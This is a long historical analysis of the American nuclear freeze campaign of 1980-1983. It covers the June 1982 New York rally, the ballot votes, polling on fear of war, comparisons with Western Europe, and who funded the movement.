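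Ground Zero Week, from 18 to 25 April 1982, reached many more people. Roger Molander, who had worked on nuclear weapons for the National Security Council under three presidents, founded the group Ground Zero in 1980 to teach the public about nuclear war. He mailed local coordinators kits with instructions for placing a marker where a bomb might fall and details of what one megaton would do to their town. The sponsors included the National Education Association, the United Auto Workers and the National Council of Churches. Maar counts events in 650 communities and "millions" of participants. Even two million would average about 3,000 per community, which is hard to believe for lectures and candlelight vigils, so the total probably includes people who only saw a film or read Molander's book.

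Molander, a former White House official, wanted citizens to take part in the debate, but he avoided partisan politics and did not ask anyone to support the freeze. His week therefore provided the public education that the freeze campaign had planned to provide itself, and others paid for it.

On 16 April, two days before Ground Zero Week began, White House aide Red Cavaney wrote that the freeze issue was likely to lead to several demonstrations that summer. He thought churchgoers and activist clergy would be especially important, and he advised against ridiculing people whose views had moral roots. During the week, Reagan said his "heart and soul" were with those who spoke of the horrors of nuclear war, but he rejected the freeze.

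### Churches, doctors and unions

Cavaney had reason to worry about the churches. By March 1982 the National Council of Churches, whose member churches had 40 million Protestants, supported a bilateral freeze. At least 70 of the country's 368 Catholic bishops had spoken out against the arms race or for a freeze. Leroy Matthiesen, the bishop of Amarillo, Texas, urged Catholics at a nearby nuclear weapons plant to consider quitting, and he set up a $10,000 fund for any who did.

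The bishops acted as a body later, in November 1982, when 276 of them met in Washington to debate a draft pastoral letter, a formal statement of teaching for American Catholics. In it they condemned the arms race and rejected the idea of a winnable nuclear war. They issued the final version in 1983. The bishops probably helped the freeze most by making it harder to dismiss its supporters as naive about communism, a charge that was easier to make against a Vietnam draft resister than a Catholic bishop. Catholic voters had narrowly preferred Reagan to Carter in 1980, and Thomas Melady, a Catholic academic in the administration, warned in April 1982 that the president's opponents were setting him against the pope. But the bishops' joint debate came five months after the June 12 rally, so it can't explain the size of the crowd.

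Religious leaders disagreed. The evangelist Billy Graham spoke against the arms race, while Jerry Falwell, head of the conservative Moral Majority, bought full-page newspaper advertisements mocking "freezeniks." But a Gallup poll found that evangelical Christians, Falwell's own audience, favored the freeze by more than three to one.

Doctors brought expertise to the campaign through Physicians for Social Responsibility, which explained the medical effects of nuclear war. The group was nearly defunct when the pediatrician Helen Caldicott became its president in 1979. Time reported in March 1982 that it had grown from ten doctors to 11,000 members, with 85 chapters in 45 states and a staff of 22. It had 16 chapters in the South, up from none the year before. At its symposiums, members described, minute by minute, what a 20-megaton bomb would do to the city where they were speaking. Its film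 *The Last Epidemic*, about an explosion over San Francisco, became a standard tool of the California petition drive. The group supported the freeze, though Caldicott considered it only a first step. Other professional groups were more cautious. The Lawyers Alliance for Nuclear Arms Control grew from 200 to 700 members in about a year without endorsing any particular proposal.

Organized labor was slow to support the freeze. Twenty-five national unions eventually did, but the AFL-CIO, the main union federation, did not do so until October 1983, more than a year after the rally. *Calling to Halt* describes educated professionals as the movement's base and notes that blue-collar workers were largely absent. Union members marched in New York, but the campaign grew mainly through churches, colleges and the professions.

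### The June 12 coalition

Freeze supporters filled the New York rally, but the freeze campaign did not organize it. The idea for the rally came after the United Nations announced a second special session on disarmament for the summer of 1982. The 1978 rally, timed for the first session, gave peace groups a precedent. The second session gave them a date, a reason for foreign delegations to come, and an audience that included governments other than Washington. The marchers arrived several days into the five-week session, on a Saturday, when the UN buildings were nearly empty.

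The historian Vincent Intondi, writing for the Arms Control Association, tentatively traces the first meeting to Cora Weiss, who ran the disarmament program at Riverside Church in New York. Leslie Cagan, an activist since the Vietnam War, became the main organizer, and the poet Kathy Engel helped recruit performers. The Foreign Policy Association also credits David Cortright of SANE and Terry Provance of the American Friends Service Committee, and thinks Provance did more than anyone to bring parts of the old anti-Vietnam War coalition into the new movement. According to culture-of-peace.info, the coalition had 130 member organizations. The sponsors included the older peace groups, the Catholic peace group Pax Christi USA, and the Southern Christian Leadership Conference, which Martin Luther King Jr. had led.

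The coalition also included communists. Myerson (2022), in *Forty Years Ago, a Million People Descended on New York's Central Park*, recalls that the Communist Party asked him to head the US Peace Council and that he was one of the rally's organizers. That autumn Reagan claimed that foreign agents had helped start the freeze campaign. Edward Boland, chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, replied that the FBI and CIA had no evidence that the Soviet Union directed or manipulated it. Having a few communists in a coalition of 130 groups doesn't contradict Boland, but it gave Reagan's allies something to cite, which the freeze campaign had tried hard to avoid.

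The main quarrel was over whether the rally should be about nuclear weapons alone or should connect disarmament with racism, poverty and American military intervention. Deutchman, reporting a talk by Intondi, writes that the disagreement nearly stopped the rally. It was still public in late April, when an article appeared with the headline "The Fight for Position in New York's June 12 Disarmament Rally", preserved in UCLA Asian American Studies Center's *War in Peace* (1982). The groups that wanted the wider agenda won, and the rally's theme was "Freeze the Arms Race—Fund Human Needs."

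The New York rally's broader agenda was the opposite of what the freeze campaign had decided at Georgetown, and of what Willens was doing in California, where he had removed the line about social spending because it would lose votes. Yet the broader agenda did not noticeably reduce attendance in New York. A ballot campaign has to keep voters who are barely convinced, while a rally needs committed people and the organizations that can bring them. "Fund Human Needs" gave groups that worked on poverty or civil rights a reason to bring their members.

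Supporters came in buses from around the country. The Christian Science Monitor's *A potpourri of protesters in New York* reported that hundreds traveled from Quebec, including eighteen who cycled from Montreal. Contingents came from Japan, Australia and Scandinavia. Four Buddhist monks had set out on foot from New Orleans in January, hoping to reach New York by June. Two thousand full buses would have carried only about 100,000 people, so most of the marchers must have come by car or train or lived in the region. Holding the event in the country's largest metropolitan area made it much easier for them to attend.

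The day began with speeches near the UN, and the marchers then walked about four miles to the Great Lawn in Central Park. Bruce Springsteen, James Taylor, Joan Baez and Linda Ronstadt performed there, and Forsberg and Caldicott spoke. "Until the arms race stops," Forsberg told the crowd, "we will not go home and be quiet." Cagan said years later that the organizers had known from requests for materials and talks with the police that the rally would be big, but nobody had known how big.

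Estimates of the rally's turnout also differed afterwards. Time's *Throngs protest nuclear arms* and *Huge turnout for anti-nuke rally*, by the student journalists Chapman and Kramer (1982), gave the lowest figures, while The Nation's *Very Civil Disobedience* and later historians gave higher ones.

| Source | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Time, June 1982 | 500,000 (150,000 marchers, and 350,000 more who joined them in the park) |
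| Chapman and Kramer, 15 June 1982 | More than 500,000 |
| The Nation, June 1982 | More than 750,000 |
| Police, mid-afternoon, according to Intondi | More than 750,000 |
| *Calling to Halt* | About 750,000 |
| Wittner | Nearly a million |
| Intondi, by the end of the day | 1 million |

The estimates differ partly because a count of the park at one moment leaves out people who had already gone home or were still in the streets, while a total for the whole day includes them. Intondi attributes the 750,000 to the police but doesn't explain who arrived at a million or how. The usual range of 750,000 to a million leans high, since two reports written within days of the rally put the crowd at around half a million. About 750,000 is the best single figure because it comes from the police, who had less reason than the organizers to exaggerate, but half a million is possible.

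By any of these figures, it was the largest political demonstration in American history up to that time. It was much less extraordinary relative to the population. The United States had about 232 million people in 1982, so 0.2 to 0.4 percent of them came. The Dutch demonstration of 1983 drew 4 percent of the country's population, though nobody there lived more than a few hours from the march.

Cagan judged the rally by the organizing that led up to it rather than by the size of the crowd. For her the main success was that groups around the country that had never worked on nuclear weapons started to do so in the months beforehand, and many kept going for years. Her account suggests that the rally helped to organize people as well as showing how many were already organized. Campaigners delivered petitions with more than 2.3 million signatures to the American and Soviet missions at the UN, at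 least twice the number of people who had come to New York.

### The House votes and the November ballot

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the freeze resolution on 23 June, eleven days after the rally. The full House debated it for nine hours on 5 August and rejected it by 204 votes to 202. Members voted instead for a substitute by William Broomfield, a Michigan Republican, in which they urged arms talks without an immediate freeze. That let opponents of the freeze tell voters that they too had voted for arms control. One opponent, John Rousselot of California, said on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Freeze Issue* (1982) that the substitute was a positive step and that he favored a freeze under the right conditions.

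The freeze did better with voters. Wisconsin approved it in September, and on 2 November it passed in eight of the nine other states that voted, losing only in Arizona. It also passed that day in the District of Columbia and in 34 of the 37 cities and counties that voted on it.

The share of the country that took part depends on what one counts. Wittner says the questions covered about a third of the electorate, the MacNeil/Lehrer Report said one voter in four, and Macmillan's *The Nuclear Freeze Movement* gives 30 percent of voters. A third fairly describes the electorate in places where the question was on the ballot, but many people there didn't vote, as is usual in midterm elections. Nukewatch puts the votes cast at about 18 million, with 10.7 million in favor, while the campaign's own figures were 11.6 million in favor and 7.9 million against. Both counts put support at about 60 percent.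 Roughly 65 million people voted nationally that year, so nearly 30 percent of voters, or about 11 percent of American adults, voted on the freeze.

California shows how much organized opposition could reduce support for the freeze. In March, early estimates gave the freeze 65 percent of the vote there. By November, administration officials had toured the state to speak against it, Reagan had told Californians that it would leave the country open to nuclear blackmail, and a small group had used broadcasting rules to get an advertisement with the actor Charlton Heston on the air. The freeze won 52 to 48. In western Massachusetts two years earlier, it had faced hardly any opposition, and a lead built under those conditions was evidently less secure than it looked.

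Andrew Kohut, the president of Gallup, made a similar point on the MacNeil/Lehrer Report a week before the vote. He said close to 70 percent of Americans supported a mutual, verifiable freeze, a figure that had barely moved in fifteen months. But the economy was a far bigger election issue. John Isaacs, who was directing money to opponents of anti-freeze congressmen, thought 2 to 5 percent of people would vote on the freeze alone, and he had reason to overstate the number. So although most Americans supported the freeze, perhaps one supporter in twenty cared enough to choose a candidate because of it. Rousselot, who opposed the California measure, thought the freeze was a visible issue in his district mainly because it was on the ballot.

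The elections still gained the freeze 26 votes in the House, by the count in *Calling to Halt*, more than enough to reverse the two-vote defeat. Supporters introduced a new resolution in January 1983, debate began on 16 March, and the House passed it on 4 May by 278 to 149. To get that majority, the sponsors had accepted amendments until little remained of Forsberg's demand. The resolution was still nonbinding, covered only weapons for which both sides could agree on verification, and allowed the United States to abandon the freeze if reductions did not follow within a set time. The Republican Senate defeated a similar resolution. A few weeks after the House vote, both chambers approved money for the MX, a new ten-warhead missile that a freeze would have stopped.

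## How much of the rise was Cold War fear

The freeze campaign grew while relations between the United States and the Soviet Union were at their worst since the early 1960s. The simplest explanation of its rise is that people became afraid of nuclear war and the campaign gave them something to do about it. If so, fear should have been low in the 1970s, when hardly anyone protested, and should have risen before the campaign did.

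### What changed between 1979 and 1982

American policy toward the Soviet Union had begun to harden a year before Reagan took office. For most of the 1970s the American and Soviet governments had pursued détente, easing tensions through trade and arms treaties. Détente was already in trouble by 12 December 1979, when the NATO allies agreed to put 572 new American missiles in Western Europe if talks failed to remove the medium-range missiles that the Soviet Union had aimed there. Soviet troops entered Afghanistan less than two weeks later, and Carter gave up on getting the SALT II treaty through the Senate. In 1980 he brought back draft registration, pushed ahead with the MX missile, and issued a directive that made "limited nuclear war" part of official strategy. Maar notes that the directive leaked almost at once.

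Reagan went further, pursuing the MX, the B-1 bomber and a new submarine missile, along with what was then the largest peacetime defense budget in American history. According to the survey researcher Tom W. Smith, in *Red in the Morning*, inflation-adjusted defense spending grew by 39 percent between 1979 and 1985, and its share of national output rose from 4.9 to 6.6 percent. In August 1981 the administration announced that it would produce neutron bombs, which kill mainly by radiation and do less damage to buildings. Within days SANE circulated a letter of protest that more than two dozen organizations signed, and twelve Catholic bishops in Texas condemned the weapon.

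Officials also talked about nuclear war as something the country could fight and survive. In October 1981 Reagan told editors that he could imagine the two sides using nuclear weapons on a battlefield without going on to all-out war. The most notorious remark came from Thomas K. Jones, a deputy under secretary of defense, who told Robert Scheer of the Los Angeles Times that people could survive a nuclear war by digging a hole, covering it with doors and piling dirt on top, "if there are enough shovels" to go around.

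Jones was reassuring people who mostly already thought their chances of surviving a nuclear war were poor. In *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, Fiske (1986) reviewed more than 50 studies and found that the share of people who rated their own chances as poor rose from about 40 percent in the 1950s to about 70 percent by 1983. She thought this was the only belief about nuclear war that had changed much since Hiroshima.

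The Los Angeles Times printed the remark in January 1982. By then the freeze had won its first vote, and the campaign had held a national conference and opened an office, so Jones can't have started the movement, but he gave volunteers something to repeat a few weeks before the town meetings in Vermont. Maar cites a New York Times editorial from that March, which noted that Reagan had avoided a reputation as a nuclear risk-taker during the 1980 election, but more than half of those polled saw him as one by the end of his first year.

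### What Americans expected

Pollsters asked Americans about the chances of another world war some 200 times between 1944 and the late 1970s. In *Public Expectations of War During the Cold War*, Mueller (1979) compared the answers from 160 of these polls with a measure of how hostile or conciliatory each side was, which two other researchers had built from New York Times front pages. After he adjusted for the length of time each question covered, this measure explained about two-thirds of the remaining variation in the answers. So until 1963, Americans' expectations of war rose and fell with the news.

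After 1963, polling organizations almost stopped asking about the likelihood of another world war, so no single series covers the years when the freeze campaign grew. The longest earlier series is Gallup's, which usually asked whether another world war was likely within five years. Smith's *The Cuban Missile Crisis and U.S. Public Opinion* (2003) reprints it from his 1988 review of nuclear anxiety. The table shows the answers alongside those to the closest later questions, which come from Mueller, *Time*, and the economics paper *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*.

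| Date | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| March 1951 | World war likely within 5 years | 76% |
| August 1959 | The same | 19% |
| September 1961 | The same | 53% |
| April 1963 | The same | 24% |
| June 1965 | The same | 34% |
| Spring 1976 | Expect the U.S. to fight in a world war within 10 years | 43% |
| Late 1981 | A real chance of nuclear war somewhere within 5 years | 63% |
| End of 1983 | At least a 50% chance of world war within 10 years | 52% |
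| 1989 | The same | 29% |

Small changes in wording change these numbers a great deal. When the Roper poll in the 1940s offered the answer that there was "a fairly good chance to avoid" a war, fewer people expected one within 25 or 30 years than expected one within ten years under the usual wording. In 1976 interviewers asked half their sample about "a war" and half about "a world war", and the results were 57 and 43 percent, respectively. The 63 percent in Time's poll comes from a question that was especially easy to agree with, since it asked only whether there was a real chance of a nuclear war anywhere in the world.

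The 1976 figure weakens the fear explanation. That year, during détente and when Forsberg thought the peace movement was close to its lowest point, 43 percent of Americans expected a world war within ten years. By the end of 1983, after two years of freeze campaigning and three years of Reagan's presidency, 52 percent put the odds at even or worse. The real increase was probably less than nine points, because someone who thought the chance was exactly even would count toward the 52 percent but might well have answered no to the 1976 question.

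Fiske thought the public's beliefs about nuclear war had changed "remarkably little" over four decades. People in a Pittsburgh survey she helped run put the chance of nuclear war in their lifetimes at about one in three on average, and people in a Chicago survey put it at one in two. Yet most people rarely thought about it. Her conclusion depends on comparing surveys with different questions, and in the Gallup series expectations swung by 30 points between 1959 and 1961. It may be fairer to say that expectations moved a lot in the short run but had no long-term trend.

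One Gallup question covers the critical years. Around each December, interviewers asked whether the coming year would be peaceful or "a troubled year with much international discord". The share expecting trouble rose from 53 percent for 1979 to 80 percent for 1980, when only 14 percent expected peace. Gallup asked about 1980 between 30 November and 3 December 1979, about three weeks before the invasion of Afghanistan. The increase was probably a response to events in Iran, where militants had seized the American embassy in early November. Public alarm about the world therefore rose sharply before the events that people usually blame for it, and four months before Forsberg published the Call.

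However, international discord covers much more than nuclear war. In December 1965, 82 percent expected a troubled year, presumably because of Vietnam. From 1981 Gallup also counted people who thought things would stay the same, so the later figures are hard to compare with the earlier ones, though they can be compared with each other. The share expecting trouble fell from 45 percent in November 1981 to 32 percent a year later, when the freeze was winning ballots across the country. By late 1983 it had risen to 55 percent.

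### Support for a freeze

Gallup repeatedly found that close to 70 percent of Americans supported a freeze, and the figure barely changed as the campaign grew. In Fiske's review, support was 77 percent and differed little by age, sex, income or education. She cites one researcher who thought such support had held steady since 1945. A Gallup poll that the Congressional Research Service cited in 1982 found that more than three-quarters favored the United States and the Soviet Union both cutting their arsenals by half.

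The Christian Science Monitor's *US public yes on freeze, no on Soviet advantage* (1982) reported that 72 percent of respondents to a New York Times/CBS poll supported a freeze, but only 30 percent would if it gave the Soviet Union an advantage. So at least 42 percent of the public supported a freeze only if it gave the Soviets no advantage, and the Reagan administration said it would give them one. Christianity Today's *Evangelicals Are of Two Minds on Nuclear Weapons Issues* similarly reported that most evangelicals approved of Reagan's arms policies but would accept a freeze under the right conditions. On several key questions, between a quarter and a third of them had no opinion.

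Fear of the Soviet Union could also work against the freeze by raising support for military spending. In the 1978 General Social Survey, a large academic poll, 29 percent of Americans said the country was spending too little on defense. In 1980, just after the invasion of Afghanistan, more than 60 percent said so. Smith's *Red in the Morning* calls this largely a short-term reaction to Soviet aggression. His earlier article, *American Attitudes Toward the Soviet Union and Communism*, adds that the public thought Carter was too soft on the Soviet government and at first preferred Reagan's harder line.

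Then support for more military spending fell by half between 1980 and 1982, the largest shift on any question in the survey's first 14 years. Smith thought this happened because Americans saw spending rising and concluded that it had risen enough, not because they had turned against the military. Extreme dislike of the Soviet Union peaked at 45 percent in 1982. Support for a nuclear arms agreement grew from 58 percent in 1975 to 71 percent in 1984.

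If Smith is right, Reagan's military buildup may have unintentionally helped the freeze. Many people would accept a halt only if the two sides were equal, and the visible increase in weapons spending made it easier to believe that they were. In October 1982, 71 percent of respondents in a Time poll said the country already had enough nuclear weapons to protect itself. The connection is a guess based on answers to separate questions, and nobody seems to have asked the same people over time about both equality and a freeze.

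### Whether fear came first

General alarm about the world came first, in late 1979. It peaked that winter, when Randy Kehler and his neighbours began collecting signatures and most of the public was turning toward higher military spending. Yet in November 1980, 59 percent of voters in the western Massachusetts districts supported a freeze. By Maar's count, the freeze won in 30 of the 33 communities there that Reagan carried. Reagan had not yet taken office, so these voters had not heard his officials talk about surviving a nuclear war.

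Fear of Reagan's policies grew alongside the campaign during 1981. A third of respondents to Newsweek's March 1982 poll thought those policies were increasing the chance of nuclear war, and the campaign grew fastest that spring and summer. But nothing in the polls rose nearly as fast as the campaign. City council endorsements increased almost ninefold between March and September 1982, while support for a freeze did not change. Expectations of war probably rose by a few percentage points or a few tens of points, depending on which poll questions one trusts.

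After 1982, fear grew while protest shrank. Gallup found the public gloomier in late 1983 than in the previous year, but no American disarmament rally in 1983 came near the size of the 1982 rally in New York. The Los Angeles Times' *Public Expects Healthier Economy* (1985) reported a national poll from January 1985 in which concern about nuclear war was still growing.

Fear therefore seems to explain why the campaign found so many willing listeners in 1981 and 1982, but it explains much less about how many of them became active. Fiske found that even then most people had never signed a petition, written to a representative or given money. She thought this was partly because they had little sense that anything they did would make a difference. The campaign's petitions and ballot questions gave them small things to do with a visible result, which fits Forsberg's view that frightened people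 needed a concrete first step.

### Meyer's argument and earlier scares

Meyer's view that experts go to the public when officials stop listening explains the timing better than fear alone does. He bases it on political scientist E. E. Schattschneider's observation that the losers in a political fight have an interest in bringing more people into it. Experts put off going to the public because the process is slow and unpredictable. They usually do it only after a sharp change, such as a new weapon, the discovery of a new danger like fallout, or a political shift like the failure of a treaty. Churches, teachers and politicians then take up the issue through sermons, courses and campaign speeches.

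The early 1980s fit this well. The Senate never voted on SALT II, and the two governments held no talks on long-range weapons between its signing in June 1979 and the end of June 1982. Former officials who would normally have made their case inside the government were making it in public. Roger Molander and William Colby backed public campaigns, and in the spring of 1982 Robert McNamara, a former secretary of defense, and three other former officials urged NATO to consider giving up the first use of nuclear weapons.

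War seemed much closer during some earlier scares than it did in 1982, so they are a harder test of whether fear produces protest. In March 1951, during the Korean War, three out of four Americans expected a world war. That was the highest level of fear measured, but protest against nuclear weapons was negligible. Meyer would expect little protest when elites are united, and leading politicians in both parties agreed on the need to resist communism. But anyone who campaigned for peace also risked being called a communist, which could explain the lack of protest equally well.

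Activists founded SANE in 1957, and the campaign against nuclear testing grew over the next two years, even though fewer people expected a world war then than at any other time in the decade. The activists were protesting fallout. *From Activism to Apathy* recounts that radioactive rain fell on Chicago in 1955 and that strontium-90 began to appear in wheat and milk in 1959. Linus Pauling and other scientists warned publicly of leukemia and genetic damage, while government scientists played down the risk. Protest grew because the public could see that experts disagreed.

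The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is the clearest case of danger without protest. Within hours of Kennedy's speech announcing a naval blockade of Cuba, a Gallup poll found 84 percent in favor of it. Researchers then interviewed 547 people in two Illinois communities they had surveyed that spring. The share who had thought about the atomic bomb or fallout in the previous week had risen from 28 to 65 percent, but only 4 percent had done anything for their own safety, and most reported no great disruption to their lives. Some interviews took place after the Soviet government had agreed to remove the missiles, so relief may have softened the answers. Two Illinois towns also can't represent the whole country. Still, people mostly supported the president, and the public part of the crisis lasted only a week, which left little time to organize anything.

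By April 1963 only 24 percent expected a world war within five years. The Partial Test Ban Treaty followed that summer, and the protests faded for most of the next two decades while both countries kept adding warheads. All of these episodes fit Meyer's point that public attention to an issue has no necessary connection with its urgency.

His argument doesn't easily explain the start of the freeze campaign. Forsberg made her speech in December 1979 and Kehler began his petition a month later, when Carter was president and still supported arms control in principle. It was Carter's opponents who had spent the previous few years taking their case to the public, through groups such as the Committee on the Present Danger, founded in 1976 to warn of Soviet military strength. Schattschneider's rule applies to them too, since they had been losing the argument inside the government. So a division among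 experts can produce a campaign for more weapons as readily as one for fewer.

Meyer also offers no way to measure in advance how closed off insiders are. It is easy to find experts who felt ignored before any large protest, but there were surely some in 1976 as well. Meyer's argument is more convincing about why protest declines. In May 1982 the White House set up a group to oppose the freeze, and one aide argued that the administration would not win over any significant part of the movement unless it adopted the "freeze language". Reagan had already proposed that the Soviet Union scrap its medium-range missiles in return for NATO not deploying its own, and talks on long-range weapons opened at the end of June. Maar, who describes the White House memos, thinks that Reagan's 1983 plan for a missile shield took away much of the campaign's remaining momentum. The administration could weaken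 the protest by appearing to do something about the arms race, without stopping it.

### Western Europe

Protests against the new NATO missiles also drew huge crowds in Western Europe, several months before the New York rally. About 300,000 people demonstrated in Bonn on 10 October 1981, about 250,000 in London two weeks later, and some 400,000 in Amsterdam on 21 November. These rough figures amount to about 0.5 percent of West Germans, 0.4 percent of the British and nearly 3 percent of the Dutch. The New York rally drew between 0.2 and 0.4 percent of Americans.

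These crowds made one-sided demands rather than calling for a freeze. The West German protesters wanted their government to withdraw its consent to the missiles. The largest British group, the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, wanted Britain to give up its own weapons whatever the Soviet Union did. The Interchurch Peace Council, which Dutch churches had set up in the 1960s, campaigned to remove nuclear weapons from the Netherlands first. Forsberg thought demands like these had kept American peace groups small. She may have been right about the United States, where the freeze had to win majorities at the ballot box. Europeans who opposed the missiles were refusing an ally's weapons, which was easier than asking people to stop their own country's program.

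Mass protests took place in many countries within a few months, so it is hard to credit the American rise mainly to Forsberg's skill or the Massachusetts vote. A shared cause is more likely, and the obvious candidates are the missiles and Reagan's first year in office. But the allies had agreed on the missiles almost two years before the largest crowds formed. Reagan's remarks about limited war may have prompted the larger protests, since such a war would have been fought in Europe, or the organizers may have needed that long to mobilize people.

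Local politics and existing organizations help explain why the crowds differed in size. The Dutch had a church-based campaign, running since 1977, with several hundred local groups. Their government had put off deciding whether to accept its share of the missiles, so campaigners could still influence the decision. The country's small size also helped. In Britain, the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament had to rebuild, growing from a few thousand national members in 1979 to about 50,000 by 1982. Soviet missiles could reach France as easily as West Germany, but the French peace movement stayed much weaker. France was not due to receive any of the new missiles, and its main parties all supported the country's own nuclear force. That fits Meyer's account better than an explanation based on fear, though France also lacked a large independent peace organization.

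### Books, films and television

Maar counts more than 100 books related to nuclear fear published between 1980 and 1982. The most influential was Jonathan Schell's *The Fate of the Earth*, which described the effects of a nuclear war in detail and argued that it could end the human species. It came out as three essays in The New Yorker in February 1982 and as a book that spring. CBS had already broadcast a five-part series on American defense in June 1981, which showed what a nuclear attack would do to Omaha, Nebraska.

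The CBS series aired seven months after the Massachusetts vote, but still early enough to have helped the campaign. Volunteers had already gathered their signatures when Schell's essays appeared, only weeks before the Vermont town meetings, so the essays may have won votes but can't explain the organizing. They probably had more influence in the following months, when the freeze reached Congress and the coalition in New York was looking for marchers. Publishers choose books they expect to sell, so some of the hundred titles must have been a response to public interest in nuclear war, even if they then added to it.

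The best-known works about nuclear war came too late to explain the campaign's rise. Scheer's book about the Reagan administration's nuclear plans, *With Enough Shovels*, appeared toward the end of 1982. In the autumn of 1983, Carl Sagan and his colleagues made public their theory of nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities would block the sun and chill the planet. On 20 November that year, about 100 million people watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas. The New York rally had taken place 17 months earlier, and the House had already passed its weakened resolution.

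It isn't clear that these later works made people more afraid. Powell finds in a University of Chicago master's thesis that predictions of imminent nuclear war peaked in 1982 and were already falling when the film and Sagan's theory appeared. Answers to Gallup's question about the coming year suggest the opposite, but the late 1983 poll began nine days before the broadcast and soon after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, so the film can't explain much of the pessimism.

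A successful film about nuclear weapons doesn't create protest on its own. Meyer describes a march to a weapons plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, in August 2023, when *Oppenheimer* was in cinemas. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists had its Doomsday Clock at 90 seconds to midnight, closer than at any time in the 1980s, but Meyer could see no more than a couple of dozen people in the organizers' own photographs.

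## Who paid for the campaign, and when the money came

The organizers of the November 1980 vote in western Massachusetts won it with $15,000 in donations. *Tra pacifismo e ambientalismo* (Santese, 2014), a doctoral thesis based on the campaign's archives, reports that the donations helped pay for radio and television spots and that 300 volunteers gave out 60,000 leaflets over nine months. Nearly 160,000 people voted on the question, so the donations came to about nine cents per vote cast.

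The American consumer price index has roughly quadrupled since then, from an average of 82.4 in 1980 to about 330 in 2026. The drive therefore cost about $60,000 in 2026 dollars, enough to pay one junior organizer for a year.

### The national office

Forsberg and Sommaripa did not want to build a new organization, and argued in an August 1980 draft of their strategy that the existing peace groups could do the work if one person coordinated them. The delegates at Georgetown in March 1981 mostly kept to this plan. They set up a National Clearinghouse to pass on information and keep groups from duplicating one another's work, but gave it no power over what local groups did. A National Committee met twice a year and hired the staff.

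Kehler remembered a budget of about $40,000 for the first year, enough for two or three modest salaries and little else. By around the end of 1982, the national campaign had 20 or more staff members in St. Louis and Washington. If they earned an average of $15,000, which is a guess, their salaries came to about $300,000 a year, more than seven times the first year's budget. The St. Louis office had opened only in December 1981, so most of these people probably started work in 1982, when the freeze was already spreading from town to town.

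Kehler's memory and a count of employees are a weak basis for estimating the campaign's budget. A better source would be the campaign's own financial reports, which are in the State Historical Society of Missouri's *Nuclear Weapons Freeze Campaign Records, 1980-1988*, a collection of 816 folders. Those reports would still leave out most of the cost of the June 12 rally, which a separate coalition organized.

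### Local groups

Most of the movement's money probably never passed through St. Louis. Colwell and Bond (1994), in *American Peace Movement Organizations*, describe the first detailed survey of a large national sample of peace groups, which Colwell carried out in 1988. She started with a directory that listed 7,700 groups in 1987, removed foundations, publications and the like, and sent questionnaires to all 492 groups that reported budgets of at least $30,000 and to a random 5 percent of the other 7,200 or so.

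The median smaller group had 63 members and spent $6,250 a year, while the median larger group had 1,500 members and spent $85,000. A group of 63 could raise $6,250 with about $100 from each member, so it didn't need foundation money, though some groups surely had outside help.

Multiplying $6,250 by 7,200 groups gives $45 million a year, which is almost certainly too high for the freeze. Groups that answered a long questionnaire were probably better organized than those that didn't, and many of them also worked on other causes, such as opposing American policy in Central America. Other factors could make the estimate too low, since the survey came several years after the peak and a few rich groups would pull the average above the median. Even a third of the total would be $15 million a year, much more than the national office's budget.

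### Foundations and wealthy donors

Foundations were paying for work on nuclear issues well before the freeze campaign. The Philanthropy Roundtable, an association of mostly conservative donors, estimates that the Ford Foundation, the Rockefeller Brothers Fund and the Rockefeller Family Fund spent about $7 million, or about $780,000 a year, on building up antinuclear groups between 1974 and 1982. The total is about $35 million in 2026 dollars, adjusting from 1978, the middle of the period. Some of the money may have gone to groups that opposed nuclear power plants rather than weapons.

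The Center for Defense Information, a Washington research group under the retired admiral Gene LaRocque, had a budget of about $300,000 in 1979, according to *The Anti-Defense Lobby Part 1* (Poole, 1979), a hostile report for the Heritage Foundation. The Field Foundation had given the center at least $530,000 since 1972. The center used its money to publish a newsletter, answer questions from journalists and congressional staff, and send its people to testify and lecture. It was trying to persuade officials and editors, and did little to recruit marchers.

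A single research group had more than seven times as much money in 1979 as the national freeze campaign had in its first year. Mass protest did not appear in the mid-1970s, as it should have if foundation grants could create it by themselves. The grants may still have helped later by keeping critics of defense policy employed and informed. LaRocque toured the country to promote the freeze, according to Peterson's *Peace Through Strength or Strength Through Peace?* (2011).

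Volunteers started the California campaign, but rich donors arrived early. Harold Willens, who had advised LaRocque's center and produced a film for it, was financing the campaign by the summer of 1981, before it collected its 700,000 signatures. Kemper writes in *More Than a FREEZE* that the other organizers welcomed his money, the press attention he brought and his standing in the Democratic Party, but that some resented his interference in a grassroots campaign.

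Willens was among the business people who backed arms control. Kemper says some of them disliked Reagan's military policy, while others traded with the Soviet Union or worried about the federal deficit. They also supported foundations that paid for research on arms control.

Sally Lilienthal, a board member of the American Civil Liberties Union in San Francisco, started the Ploughshares Fund in her living room in 1981 to raise money for disarmament and peace groups. InfluenceWatch, a conservative website that profiles donors and advocacy groups, reports that she raised $100,000 that year. It also cites a 1988 newspaper story about an anonymous donor who gave $250,000 a year for the fund's running costs, so that other gifts could go entirely to grants. Ploughshares has since distributed more than $100 million, so its role in 1981 and 1982 is easy to overrate. One early grant that InfluenceWatch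 singles out supported American scientists who went to Moscow to argue for seismic monitoring of a test ban, which was useful to arms control but did not bring people to demonstrations.

Two other large donors arrived only after the rally. Joan Kroc, who had inherited the McDonald's fortune, spent millions in 1985 on disarmament advertisements and on reprinting Helen Caldicott's book *Missile Envy*. The John Merck Fund's *Disarmament Grantmaking* dates the fund's first disarmament grants to 1986, six years after the Call, and Forsberg's institute was among the first recipients. Between 1987 and 2001 the fund gave 482 disarmament grants worth $16.5 million, an average of about $34,000 each, which would have nearly paid for the freeze campaign's first year.

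The table converts the main figures to 2026 dollars. The multiplier is the 2026 price index, about 330, divided by the average index for the original year.

| Year | Item | Amount then | Multiplier | 2026 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | Center for Defense Information, annual budget | $300,000 | 4.5 | $1.4 million |
| 1980 | Western Massachusetts vote | $15,000 | 4.0 | $60,000 |
| 1981 | National freeze campaign, first year | $40,000 | 3.6 | $144,000 |
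| 1981 | Ploughshares Fund, first year | $100,000 | 3.6 | $360,000 |
| 1982 | Salaries for 20 national freeze staff (estimate) | $300,000 | 3.4 | $1.0 million |
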